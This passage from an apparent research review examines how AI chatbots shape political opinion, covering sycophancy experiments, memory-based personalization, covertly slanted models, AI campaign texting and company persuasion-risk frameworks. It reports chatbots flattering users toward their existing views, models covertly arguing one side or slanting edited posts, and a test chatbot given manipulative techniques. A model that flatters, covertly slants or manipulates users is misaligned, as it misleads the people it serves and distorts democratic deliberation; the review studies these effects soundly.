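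Some individual answers changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democrat with it on. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 (leaning Democratic) with memory off and 0 (neutral) with it on. Both answers moved toward the user's party, but in Ohio this made the answer more balanced.

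These results are preliminary, and the group says the numbers may change as it refines its methods. The comparison may also miss some personalization, because a chatbot can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The audit is good causal evidence that memory affects the answers, since the same person asked the same question with memory on and off, but it didn't measure whether those answers changed anyone's opinion.

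### Long conversations produce more agreement

Neutral questions written by political scientists give a chatbot little to agree with. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an argument. Another AI model played five kinds of American, from a right-wing populist to a left-wing activist, and tried to win ChatGPT and Grok over on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user.

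These figures are much more dramatic than the Princeton ones, but they don't describe ordinary use, in which few people argue with a chatbot until it gives in. The simulated users were all told to persuade the chatbot, and all but one, a centrist, were activists or committed partisans.

To check whether something similar happens with real people, Bisbee and colleagues analysed 7,674 political conversations from a public collection. They scored whether the user and the chatbot each used conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant", or liberal ones, such as "undocumented worker". On a scale from −1 to 1, each one-point increase in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point increase in the chatbot's. Chatbots therefore tend to repeat people's political vocabulary, but that is a weak form of agreement, since a chatbot may use someone's term for a tax just to make clear which tax it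 means.

### Agreeable chatbots make views more extreme

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested its effects on political views in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans talked about gun control with a chatbot that either validated or questioned their opinion, while a comparison group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and health care.

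Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and increased their certainty, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effects. Because this study included both people who heard their own side and a neutral comparison group, it provides the evidence of reinforcement that the candidate experiments couldn't. It also shows that a chatbot can reinforce people's views by taking their side, even when it isn't advocating for a cause.

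The third experiment separated flattery from information by having some chatbots validate people without giving facts. People's views became more extreme mainly because of one-sided facts, while validation explained most of their enjoyment. A less gushing chatbot might therefore be less pleasant but not much less polarizing if it still chooses facts that suit the user.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains mathematically why selected facts can mislead even someone who reasons well. Suppose a renter thinks there is a 50% chance that rent control makes landlords neglect repairs, and she asks a chatbot for examples. If she thinks the examples are typical of rent-controlled buildings, she might consider each case of neglect twice as likely if her suspicion is true than if it is false. After three examples, her odds rise from even to 8 to 1, or 89%. But if the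 chatbot picked the examples because they fit her suspicion, it could have found three whether or not the suspicion was true. The examples are then almost no evidence for it, and she should have stayed near 50%.

In the accompanying experiment, which wasn't about politics, people had to work out a hidden rule behind sets of numbers. Those who used GPT with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident on average. Ordinary chatbots are often agreeable in other settings too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, though mostly in personal matters.

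These results shouldn't be combined into a forecast, because Rathje and colleagues told their sycophantic chatbots to validate people, whereas ChatGPT's memory moved answers by less than a tenth of a point. Sycophancy can reinforce political views, but how much it does so in ordinary use depends on how agreeable chatbots are about politics, which probably varies by model and by how people talk to them.

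### Which chatbots do partisans choose?

People may also seek out chatbots that agree with them. In a study by Rathje and colleagues, participants consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots when given a choice. They also rated the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone trying to avoid political bias could therefore choose the chatbot that flatters them most.

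There is much less evidence about which commercial chatbots Democrats and Republicans choose. For now, ChatGPT's large lead limits how far they can split between different chatbots, but that could change because AI companies are becoming associated with one party or the other.

Choosing a chatbot for its politics may also have less effect than choosing a news channel. Digital Trends describes a *Washington Post* test in which Grok gave more right-leaning answers than other chatbots but still presented left-leaning arguments more often. Arya, which the social network Gab markets around Christian and conservative values, also frequently gave left-leaning answers. A *Financial Times* analysis, as reported by Hvylya, instead placed Grok at the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek at the centre-left, all closer to the middle than many voters. By that measure, a strongly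 conservative person who switched to Grok would still get answers more moderate than her own views. But the analysis compared chatbots' positions with people's survey answers, so it didn't show that using the chatbots moderates anyone.

Of the three routes to reinforcement, the choice of chatbot has the weakest causal evidence. Randomized experiments have shown that slanted questions and sycophantic answers can both change people's beliefs. The best experiment on switching between sources with different politics is still the one with Fox and CNN, but a chatbot that answers almost any question is very different from a channel that decides what to cover.

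### A hidden slant can also move people against their party

The trust that makes agreeable answers persuasive can also lead people to accept answers that go against their party. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. None of the participants knew that the chatbot might be slanted. In one task, they used it to learn about two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage, and the Lacey Act, a law on trade in wildlife.

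On policies that conservatives usually favour, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift, compared with Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot had 2.2 times the odds of a more liberal shift. On policies that liberals usually favour, the conservative chatbot moved both parties to the right, with about four times the odds for each. This looks like parallel updating, since the same slant reinforced one party's usual position and moved the other party away from its own.

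In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing a budget among four services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and revised it. The table shows how the shares changed among people whose chatbot leaned toward the other party.

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 points | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
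| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 points | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Fisher and colleagues also compared these before-to-after changes with the changes among people who used the neutral chatbot. In that comparison, four of the eight shifts were significant: both parties' shifts on education, the Democrats' shift on veterans, and the Republicans' shift on public safety.

The experiment favoured persuasion in several ways. Most participants knew little about the policies, and people with firmer views would probably have moved less. About 81% began by asking the chatbot what the policy was, and in the budget task 48% asked for its opinion. Participants also had to discuss the subject on which the chatbot had a slant. In the eight-week study of basic income, the subject often never came up, and the effect was far smaller.

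A hidden slant can also influence people who aren't asking the AI questions. Sharma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about a topic with an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Both their text and their opinions afterwards reflected the assistant's slant.

Fisher and colleagues found that participants who noticed the chatbot's slant were influenced about as much as those who didn't, while those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. Participants weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so the comparisons don't show that spotting bias is useless or that teaching people about AI would protect them. Still, noticing a slant may not be enough to prevent its influence when people have consulted only the chatbot on a subject they know little about.

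## How do campaigns use AI, and does it persuade voters or turn them out?

Before the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns used AI to hold text-message conversations with voters. Nobody has yet published a randomized test of whether those conversations changed anyone's vote or got more people to the polls. Experiments in other settings suggest that chatbots can prompt sympathetic people to act, and that the hardest part of persuading opponents, for a campaign, is getting them to reply.

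### Text conversations in 2026

Campaigns that use AI to text voters give a vendor's system material such as the candidate's biography and policies. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that a person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. One vendor, Convos, said it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had signed about 50 by mid-2026.

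Before the April election for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, worked with Convos to text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that, according to the group, over 10,000 of them responded. The group said it aimed to help voters make an informed decision, but the chatbot relied only on the group's own material, so this was persuasion. Taylor won easily, but fewer than one recipient in a hundred replied, so the result isn't evidence that the texts worked.

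Other campaigns focus more on listening. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who dislikes AI but used it to text voters because he wanted them to feel heard. These systems also record what each voter cares about, which can help a campaign decide what to say later to persuade them or turn them out.

Both examples come from the Democratic side, although experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists were using AI to simulate voters' attitudes, and that one operative expected AI agents to start phoning voters to persuade them. Vendors say many clients prefer to keep quiet about their AI texting, so the public examples may not be typical.

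### Vendors count replies, not votes

Another vendor, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It also said that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If each text had gone to a different person, 125,000 to 250,000 people would have replied, so either the company counts only longer exchanges as conversations, or many people received several texts.

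Even accurate counts would measure only engagement. Someone who texts a chatbot for an hour may be changing her mind, arguing with it, or enjoying a chat about a candidate she already supports. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher quoted in The Spokesman-Review, expected campaigns to find it very hard to get people to engage with these chatbots outside experiments, and the Wisconsin reply rate of about 0.9% supports his prediction.

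### Reminders raise turnout slightly

The best field evidence on chatbots and turnout is older than modern language models. *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020) studied Resistbot, a political chatbot that people already used. Resistbot reminded some users to vote and told them where and when they could. The reminder raised turnout in a 2019 election by 1.8 percentage points, and earlier experiments in 2018 found smaller but statistically significant increases. Resistbot supplied the data and paid Mann a small fee, but had no right to review the paper.

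Ordinary campaign texts have had a smaller effect. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* reports that they raised turnout by 0.25 points in the 2018 midterms compared with people who received no texts. Resistbot's larger effect could be due to its users, who had chosen to use a political service, or to the election, since a reminder may matter more when people could easily forget the vote. To measure what conversation adds, researchers would have to send people from the same group either a chatbot's reminder or a plain text.

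Newer experiments have relied on what people say about voting. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) randomly gave California voters either a chatbot or a conventional digital guide to the state's 2024 ballot measures. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions but had no clear effect on whether or how they said they had voted. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, in which a chatbot raised people's stated intention to vote.

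### Supporters act, others change their minds

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* comes closest to comparing mobilization with persuasion. In two experiments, an AI tried to get paid survey participants in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and child poverty. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the 2025 experiment and 19.7 points in the 2026 one, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

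Attitudes moved mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from existing supporters. This makes sense because a supporter may need only a push to sign, while someone who goes from strongly to mildly opposing the petition still has no reason to. The researchers found that ceiling effects didn't explain the pattern, but they treated the analysis as exploratory.

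The best instructions for the AI also depended on whether the goal was to change attitudes or to get people to act. Telling the AI to provide facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it raised petition signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies in the 2026 experiment. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. A campaign that chooses a chatbot by how well it changes attitudes could therefore end up with one that is poor at raising turnout. But signing a petition during a paid survey takes a minute or two, while voting takes more effort on another day, so these effects are a poor guide to how many extra votes a chatbot could produce.

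### Informing young voters without taking sides

Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues tested whether a neutral chatbot could draw young people toward a party simply by informing them. They ran three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who didn't identify with any party. The largest, with 2,000 people, took place shortly before the 2024 US election. The chatbot asked participants which issues mattered to them and used party platforms, speeches and voter guides to explain where the parties stood.

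Macdonald (2026) reports that participants' knowledge of the parties' positions improved by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and about 4 points on others. Other measures, including party preference and voting intention, changed little. The researchers' preprint, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions*, reports weaker effects on vote preferences and party evaluations than on knowledge. Sevi suggests that American politics may be so polarized that these voters didn't want to align with a party.

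A conventional voting-advice tool, which compares a person's answers on policy with the parties' positions and shows which party is closest, had more influence in Britain. *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* found that using one during the 2024 general election shifted party preferences in line with the advice. Being told which party is the best match may influence people more than learning the parties' positions does. British voters also had more parties to choose from, so switching to a similar one may have been easier than crossing from one American party to the other.

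### What does a persuaded voter cost?

A campaign chatbot has to persuade enough people to justify the cost of reaching them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated that cost by treating receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. In their survey experiment, both a chatbot and a video raised support for the in-state tuition policy by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained roughly a month later, and they used that figure as the lasting effect of a conversation.

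They then spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to talk to the chatbot without pay, which produced 55 conversations. Including the cost of running the chatbot, each conversation cost $3.68. Since 5 in every 100 conversations produce a lasting supporter, each supporter costs about $74.

| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
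|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The published version gives a range of $48 to $75 for chatbots, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

The chatbots look cheaper than the advertisement mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that the advertisement would keep only 1% of its survey effect on YouTube. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign practitioners they asked, whose median answer was 14%. They chose the lowest because experts tend to be overconfident and field experiments usually find minimal effects. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. It would be cheaper than all three chatbot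 methods if it kept just over 2% of its survey effect.

The chatbots, by contrast, kept 100% of theirs. If they also kept only 14%, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. The researchers acknowledge this problem and noticed that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific did. So the $100 figure is closer to a worst case for advertising, while $48 to $74 is closer to a best case for chatbots.

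A "persuaded voter" here also means someone who supports a policy, not someone who casts a vote. Winning votes for a well-known candidate would probably cost more. The US election chatbots raised their candidate's share by only about 2 points immediately after the conversation, so a vote won through Prolific would cost about $120 even if none of the effect faded.

### From people contacted to people moved

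The table shows each step for the paid Meta invitation and the Wisconsin texts. The Wisconsin figures for people who stayed are estimates based on Vector Political's rate for long exchanges. The last row uses an assumed rate of 5 lastingly persuaded people for every 100 who stay.

| Step | Paid Meta invitation | Wisconsin texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 8,253 | 1,100,000 |
| Replied | 102 | 10,000 |
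| Stayed | 73 (at least two messages) | 1,000 to 2,000 (ten or more texts) |
| Moved | about 4 | 50 to 100 |

If everyone who replied counted, the Wisconsin total would rise to 500, still a tiny share of the people contacted.

Chen and colleagues think that traditional methods scale better for now because people have to choose to talk to a chatbot, while an unskippable advertisement also reaches uninterested viewers. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the US, so recruiting there could persuade only about 5,500 voters. They estimate that the Meta invitation could lead to 57,000 persuaded voters, but only by reaching 130 million adults. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000.

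These estimates are surprisingly close per person reached. If the Meta invitation also reached 42 million people, it would persuade about 18,600. The stronger reason to doubt that chatbots would scale is that the reply rate might fall. The most willing people may answer early, and Chen and colleagues note that people may have responded more readily because a university ran the advertisements. The campaign would also have to pay hundreds of thousands of people to talk.

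More persuasive models would help only with people who reply to the invitation, and wouldn't reduce the number who ignore it. In the newer experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video on in-state tuition. If the lasting effect of a conversation grew by the same proportion, the estimated cost would fall to between $32 and $49 per persuaded voter.

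A company whose chatbot people already use wouldn't have to recruit anyone, but its chatbot would still need openings to bring up politics. In an eight-week experiment published about three weeks after the midterms, Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested questions to their app to create more openings, but the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had over twice as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them as people whose chats offered the fewest, but their views didn't shift more. Users were also slightly less willing to keep using the app. The experiment didn't involve a candidate or measure turnout, and only about 0.7% of conversations on the app concerned the midterms.

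### Why campaigns have reasons to contact supporters

Supporters are probably more willing than opponents to answer a campaign's texts, though the reply rates that vendors gave NPR don't separate the two groups. Supporters are also more valuable to a turnout campaign. If a text raises turnout by 0.25 percentage points, as in 2018, sending it to 1.1 million people produces 2,750 extra voters, and the campaign's gain depends on how many of them prefer its candidate.

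- If they are undecided and split 55 to 45 in the candidate's favour, her margin grows by 275 votes.
- If they are supporters and split 95 to 5, it grows by 2,475 votes.

Persuading 500 of the undecided people would add 500 votes to her margin if they would otherwise have stayed home, or up to 1,000 if they would have backed her opponent. Persuasion is therefore the better use of the undecided list, but a simple reminder to supporters could win more votes than either use of that list, and it doesn't require AI.

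Turnout is also easier to measure than persuasion, because American states record who voted but not whom they voted for. A campaign can leave a random group of voters off its contact list and later compare their voting records with those of the voters on the list. To measure persuasion, it has to survey people, and those who liked the chatbot may be more likely to answer. A campaign that spends money on what it can show to be working will tend to favour turnout, even where persuasion would win more votes.

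No published field experiment has tested whether AI conversations win more votes by converting voters or by getting them to vote. That would require randomly assigning voters to a conversation meant to convert them, one meant to get them to vote, or neither, and then comparing the net votes gained.

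## When would persuasive AI narrow the gap between the parties, and when would it widen it?

Persuasive AI would narrow the gap between the parties' views if people heard enough arguments from the other side, and widen it if they heard almost nothing but their own side's. How many are enough depends on how far an argument moves opponents compared with supporters. Nobody has measured AI's effect on the gap across a whole electorate, so the best answers come from simple arithmetic and formal models. Experiments support some of their assumptions better than others.

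### A worked example

Suppose two parties of equal size disagree about a higher minimum wage. On a scale from 0 (oppose) to 100 (support), the Left Party's supporters average 70 and the Right Party's average 30. An AI argument moves the party that disagrees with it 4 points toward its position, and the party that already agrees 1 point further in that direction.

If everyone hears one argument from each side, the Left Party gains 1 point and loses 4, ending at 67. The Right Party rises 3 points, to 33.

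| Who hears what | Left Party | Right Party | Gap | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI arguments | 70 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Everyone hears both sides | 67 | 33 | 34 | 50 |
| Each party hears only its own side | 71 | 29 | 42 | 50 |
| Everyone hears only the case for the increase | 71 | 34 | 37 | 52.5 |

In the last row, only one side has the AI. The gap still narrows, but public opinion as a whole shifts toward that side.

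Most people would hear some mixture. Suppose a Left Party supporter hears ten arguments, eight for the increase and two against. The eight raise her support by 8 points in total and the two lower it by 8, so she ends where she began. With these numbers, the gap widens only if more than 80% of the arguments people hear come from their own side. In general:

break-even share = opponents' shift ÷ (opponents' shift + supporters' shift)

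| Response to an argument | Opponents' shift | Supporters' shift | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents move more | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Parallel updating | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Supporters move more | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Backlash | −1 | 1 | None |

Under parallel updating, the gap widens whenever people hear more from their own side than from the other. A one-sided campaign heard by both parties would shift them equally and leave the gap at 40. Rand Paul's article on the flat tax resembles the third row, since it moved Republicans about twice as far as Democrats. If arguments from each side moved that side's own party further, even an equal mix would push the parties apart.

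If opposing arguments cause backlash, every argument widens the gap, so there is no break-even share. If the backlash is stronger than the reinforcement, people who hear both sides end up further apart than people who hear only their own, so echo chambers would limit polarization. *Impact of independence on polarization of opinions* (2019) suggests this possibility, based on models in which simulated people copy some opinions and oppose others. But experiments have found very little backlash. Even when Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue covertly about basic income, the estimated effects were slightly in the direction of its arguments for both initial supporters (0.02 standard deviations) and initial opponents (0.06).

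### Which threshold is realistic?

In the largest British study, people who initially disagreed shifted by 15.2 points and everyone else probably shifted by 4 to 8, which implies a break-even share between 66% and 79%.

The break-even share is probably lower for parties, because some of each party's supporters disagree with its position. Suppose a quarter of them do, and an argument moves people who disagree with it by 15.2 points and everyone else by 6. On average, it then moves the party whose position it supports by 8.3 points and the other party by 12.9, which lowers the break-even share to 61%.

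The example also assumes that everyone hears the arguments and that the effects last. If only 1 person in 100 heard both sides, the gap would narrow by 0.06 points instead of 6. If the effects faded as much as they did in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 6-point narrowing would shrink to less than 1 point within months.

It is also unclear whether the effects of repeated arguments add up. Weekly surveys in the basic income experiment did not clearly show that the effect of the covert arguments grew over time, but participants had only two or three relevant conversations on average.

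### What politicians might do with cheaper persuasion

The worked example takes what people hear as given, but *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what people in power would do if shaping public opinion cost less. A ruling elite chooses between two policies and needs the support of at least half the public. Its preferred policy can change at random from one period to the next. The elite can pay to shift public support, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

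Suppose the elite values its preferred policy at 1 unit, and shifting a fraction x of the public costs 40x². If 80% of the public backs the other policy, the elite has to shift 30% of the public to reach 50% support. That would cost 3.6 units, more than the policy is worth, so the elite doesn't try. If AI cuts the cost to 10x², the same shift costs 0.9 units and is worth paying for. The elite stops at 50% because winning over more people would cost more and gain it nothing.

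The elite also has a reason to keep the public divided when most people agree with it. If its own preference later changes, winning over a public split near 50–50 takes less persuasion than reversing a large majority. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model never moves opinion away from an even split, and that cheaper persuasion makes opinion move toward an even split faster.

The result changes when two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power, because an evenly split public is also cheap for the rival to win back. The one in power may therefore build a majority just large enough that the rival won't pay to reverse it. If persuasion costs 10x², that majority is about 82%. Below 4x², even unanimous support isn't safe, because the rival could shift half the public for less than 1 unit. For this reason, very cheap persuasion pushed opinion back toward an even split in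 Kunievsky's simulations over many periods.

Kunievsky measures polarization by how close the public is to an even split, not by the gap between the parties. If the averages in the worked example were percentages of people who support the increase, half the public would support it whether the gap was 34 or 42. Cheaper persuasion could therefore increase polarization in Kunievsky's sense while the parties moved closer together.

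The experiments give only limited support to the model's assumptions. Cost estimates don't clearly show that chatbots persuade more cheaply than advertising. The model also assumes that opinion stays where an elite leaves it until someone pays to move it again, but most measured effects faded within months. If opinion drifts back on its own, an elite gains less from preparing the public for a future change of policy.

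### Could partisans' chatbots drift apart?

People also choose which chatbots they use, and developers may adapt chatbots to their users. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe how this process could reinforce itself. Democrats and Republicans prefer different chatbots, each developer trains its chatbot on feedback from its own users, and the chatbots move apart politically. Partisans then have more reason to use different ones.

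In one experiment, 1,884 Americans chose among four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The parties' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and by 19.9 in a later one that paid people for accurate answers.

In a simplified market with two chatbots, those differences would lead 55% to 60% of people to choose the one that leaned their way. Even if each chatbot argued only for its own party, 55% to 60% of the arguments people heard would come from their own side. That is well below the 80% threshold, but close to the 61% estimate for parties that are divided internally. Real chatbots are far less partisan, so the actual share is probably lower unless they tailor their arguments to each user. ChatGPT's memory adds only a small slant toward the user's party.

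Törnberg and colleagues tested whether feedback could make chatbots more partisan by training pairs of identical models on simulated preferences. One copy's simulated users were 90% Democrats, and the other's were 90% Republicans. Depending on the model, the two copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties strongly disagree. The test was deliberately extreme, since real audiences are much less divided. In a smaller test, giving both copies feedback from the whole population reduced the differences from 31.9% of answers to 3.8%, so developers may be able to prevent most of the drift.

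The researchers then simulated 5,000 users choosing among four chatbots. Small initial differences grew only if users cared enough about a chatbot's politics and the chatbots responded strongly enough to feedback. The experiment on people's choices is consistent with either outcome. No one has shown that people would switch chatbots because of the differences this kind of training produces.

A single chatbot could also divide people by telling each of them what they want to hear. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off its advice makes the user feel. Users who understand this can correct for the slant, but they still learn less because the answers depend less on the facts. Users who underestimate the slant mistake agreement for evidence, and their beliefs about the facts shift toward their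 political views.

In this model, the distortion matters most when people's beliefs and political preferences conflict. Someone who wants a higher minimum wage but suspects it would reduce employment has more to lose from a flattering answer than someone who already thinks the increase is harmless. If such doubts keep some partisans near the middle, a chatbot that removes those doubts could widen the gap.

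### Mobilization changes the electorate

Suppose each party in the worked example has 1,000 supporters, of whom 600 vote. The Left Party's AI persuades another 60 Left supporters to vote. The party wins 660 votes to 600, and the average opinion among voters rises from 50 to 51. The gap between the parties is still 40 because nobody's opinion has changed.

Mobilization can also widen the gap among voters if it works best on people with strong views. Suppose half the Left Party's supporters are at 60 and half are at 80, and all 60 extra voters come from the group at 80. The average Left Party voter would then be at about 71. If the Right Party mobilizes its own strongest supporters in the same way, the gap among voters grows to nearly 42, about the same as when each party hears only its own side.

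A test of persuasion can't predict these effects. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found no evidence of a correlation between how much AI changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behaviour. A model of an election therefore needs separate estimates of AI's effects on opinion and turnout.

### When a smaller gap is a bad sign

A smaller gap may only mean that one side has more power to persuade. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found that language models asked to improve people's social media posts slanted them, for example by making them more favourable to gun control, even when told to preserve their meaning. In the researchers' mathematical model, people's opinions depend on both their initial opinions and the edited posts they read.

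Suppose people give 30% of the weight to their initial opinion and 70% to posts from their own party, and an AI moves every post a tenth of the way toward 75. At first, this raises the average opinion in the posts by 2.5 points. But people then adjust to what they read and write new posts, which the AI edits again. Under their equation, the Left Party eventually reaches 71 and the Right Party 38.5. The gap shrinks from 40 to about 32, and the overall average rises by 4.7 points, although neither party has read anything from the other.

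In simulations on real social networks, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the AI's initial bias. That is the largest result across many settings, and the model has not been tested on real changes in public opinion.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined the instructions that the social network X gives Grok for explaining users' posts. In a test with 78 posts about abortion, Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The bias was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. They didn't measure whether the explanations changed anyone's mind, but a platform can alter what its users read by changing one instruction.

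Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both parties had access to the same AI, the company supplying it could still decide which positions it will argue for. But cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer opponents.

Parties can also move closer together because both believe false claims. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If a chatbot invents evidence for both sides of the minimum wage debate, the parties may end up closer, at 67 and 33, but less informed than before.

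Nor does a smaller gap in opinions mean that the parties like each other more, since views and feelings can change separately.

### Why democracy needs people to change their minds

Cross-party persuasion isn't always a threat. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic governments depend on persuasion for their authority. Ideally, voters and policymakers consider evidence for a range of views and change their minds when they hear a better argument. But this requires reliable information about many positions, which a one-sided or inaccurate chatbot doesn't provide.

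If nobody crossed party lines, elections would depend mainly on which side had more supporters and got more of them to vote. Parties would have little reason to answer their opponents' objections. A chatbot that persuades people with accurate arguments, and leaves the other side free to reply, could therefore make politics more responsive even if it changes who wins.

Mobilization can help people act on views they already hold without misleading them about a policy, and higher turnout can make an electorate more representative. But if only one party can afford to mobilize its supporters, it can win without persuading anyone that its policies are better. Discouraging opponents from voting, as researchers told the US election chatbots to do, is harder to defend, because it reduces the influence of people's views without giving them any reason to change their minds.

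## How should tests of persuasion risk measure who is moved?

A test of persuasion risk should report results for opponents and supporters separately and count how many people change sides. Google DeepMind already does some of this. But neither its safety rules nor OpenAI's specify how many opponents a model would have to convert, or how many supporters' views it would have to harden, to be too risky to release.

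### How AI companies classify persuasion

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they look for in new models and the precautions they will take if they find them. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, but dropped it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria, though it didn't go through them one by one. It said it would instead rely on measures such as investigating misuse and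 banning the use of its products for political campaigning.

The models can still be made to argue despite the ban. In an August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots from four companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation. The experiment was an academic survey, but a campaign could give a model very similar instructions.

In May 2026, OpenAI again included manipulation among its published risks, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements such as the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", including election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI divides cyberattack and weapons risks into three tiers of severity but has set none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues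 that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing models beforehand.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory and doesn't specify in the definition how large a change counts as substantial or whose beliefs have to change.

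### How Google counts people who switch sides

To test Gemini 3 Pro, Google recruited 610 people in Britain. Some talked with a chatbot that had instructions to change their view and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards arguing for one side. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the chatbot outperformed the flashcards on most measures but did not significantly outperform the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the results were not near its alert threshold, but it doesn't state that threshold in its account of the test.

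*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies covering public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the US, Britain and India. In the policy studies, participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then talked with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of one-sided cards. If participants started out opposed to the argument, the researchers recorded whether their rating crossed 50, which they called a belief flip. If participants already agreed or were at exactly 50, the researchers recorded whether their belief became stronger.

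On policy, the chatbot produced more flips and more strengthening than the cards did, so the same model could convert some people and reinforce the views of others. The chatbot also made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no significant effect on whether they donated part of a bonus.

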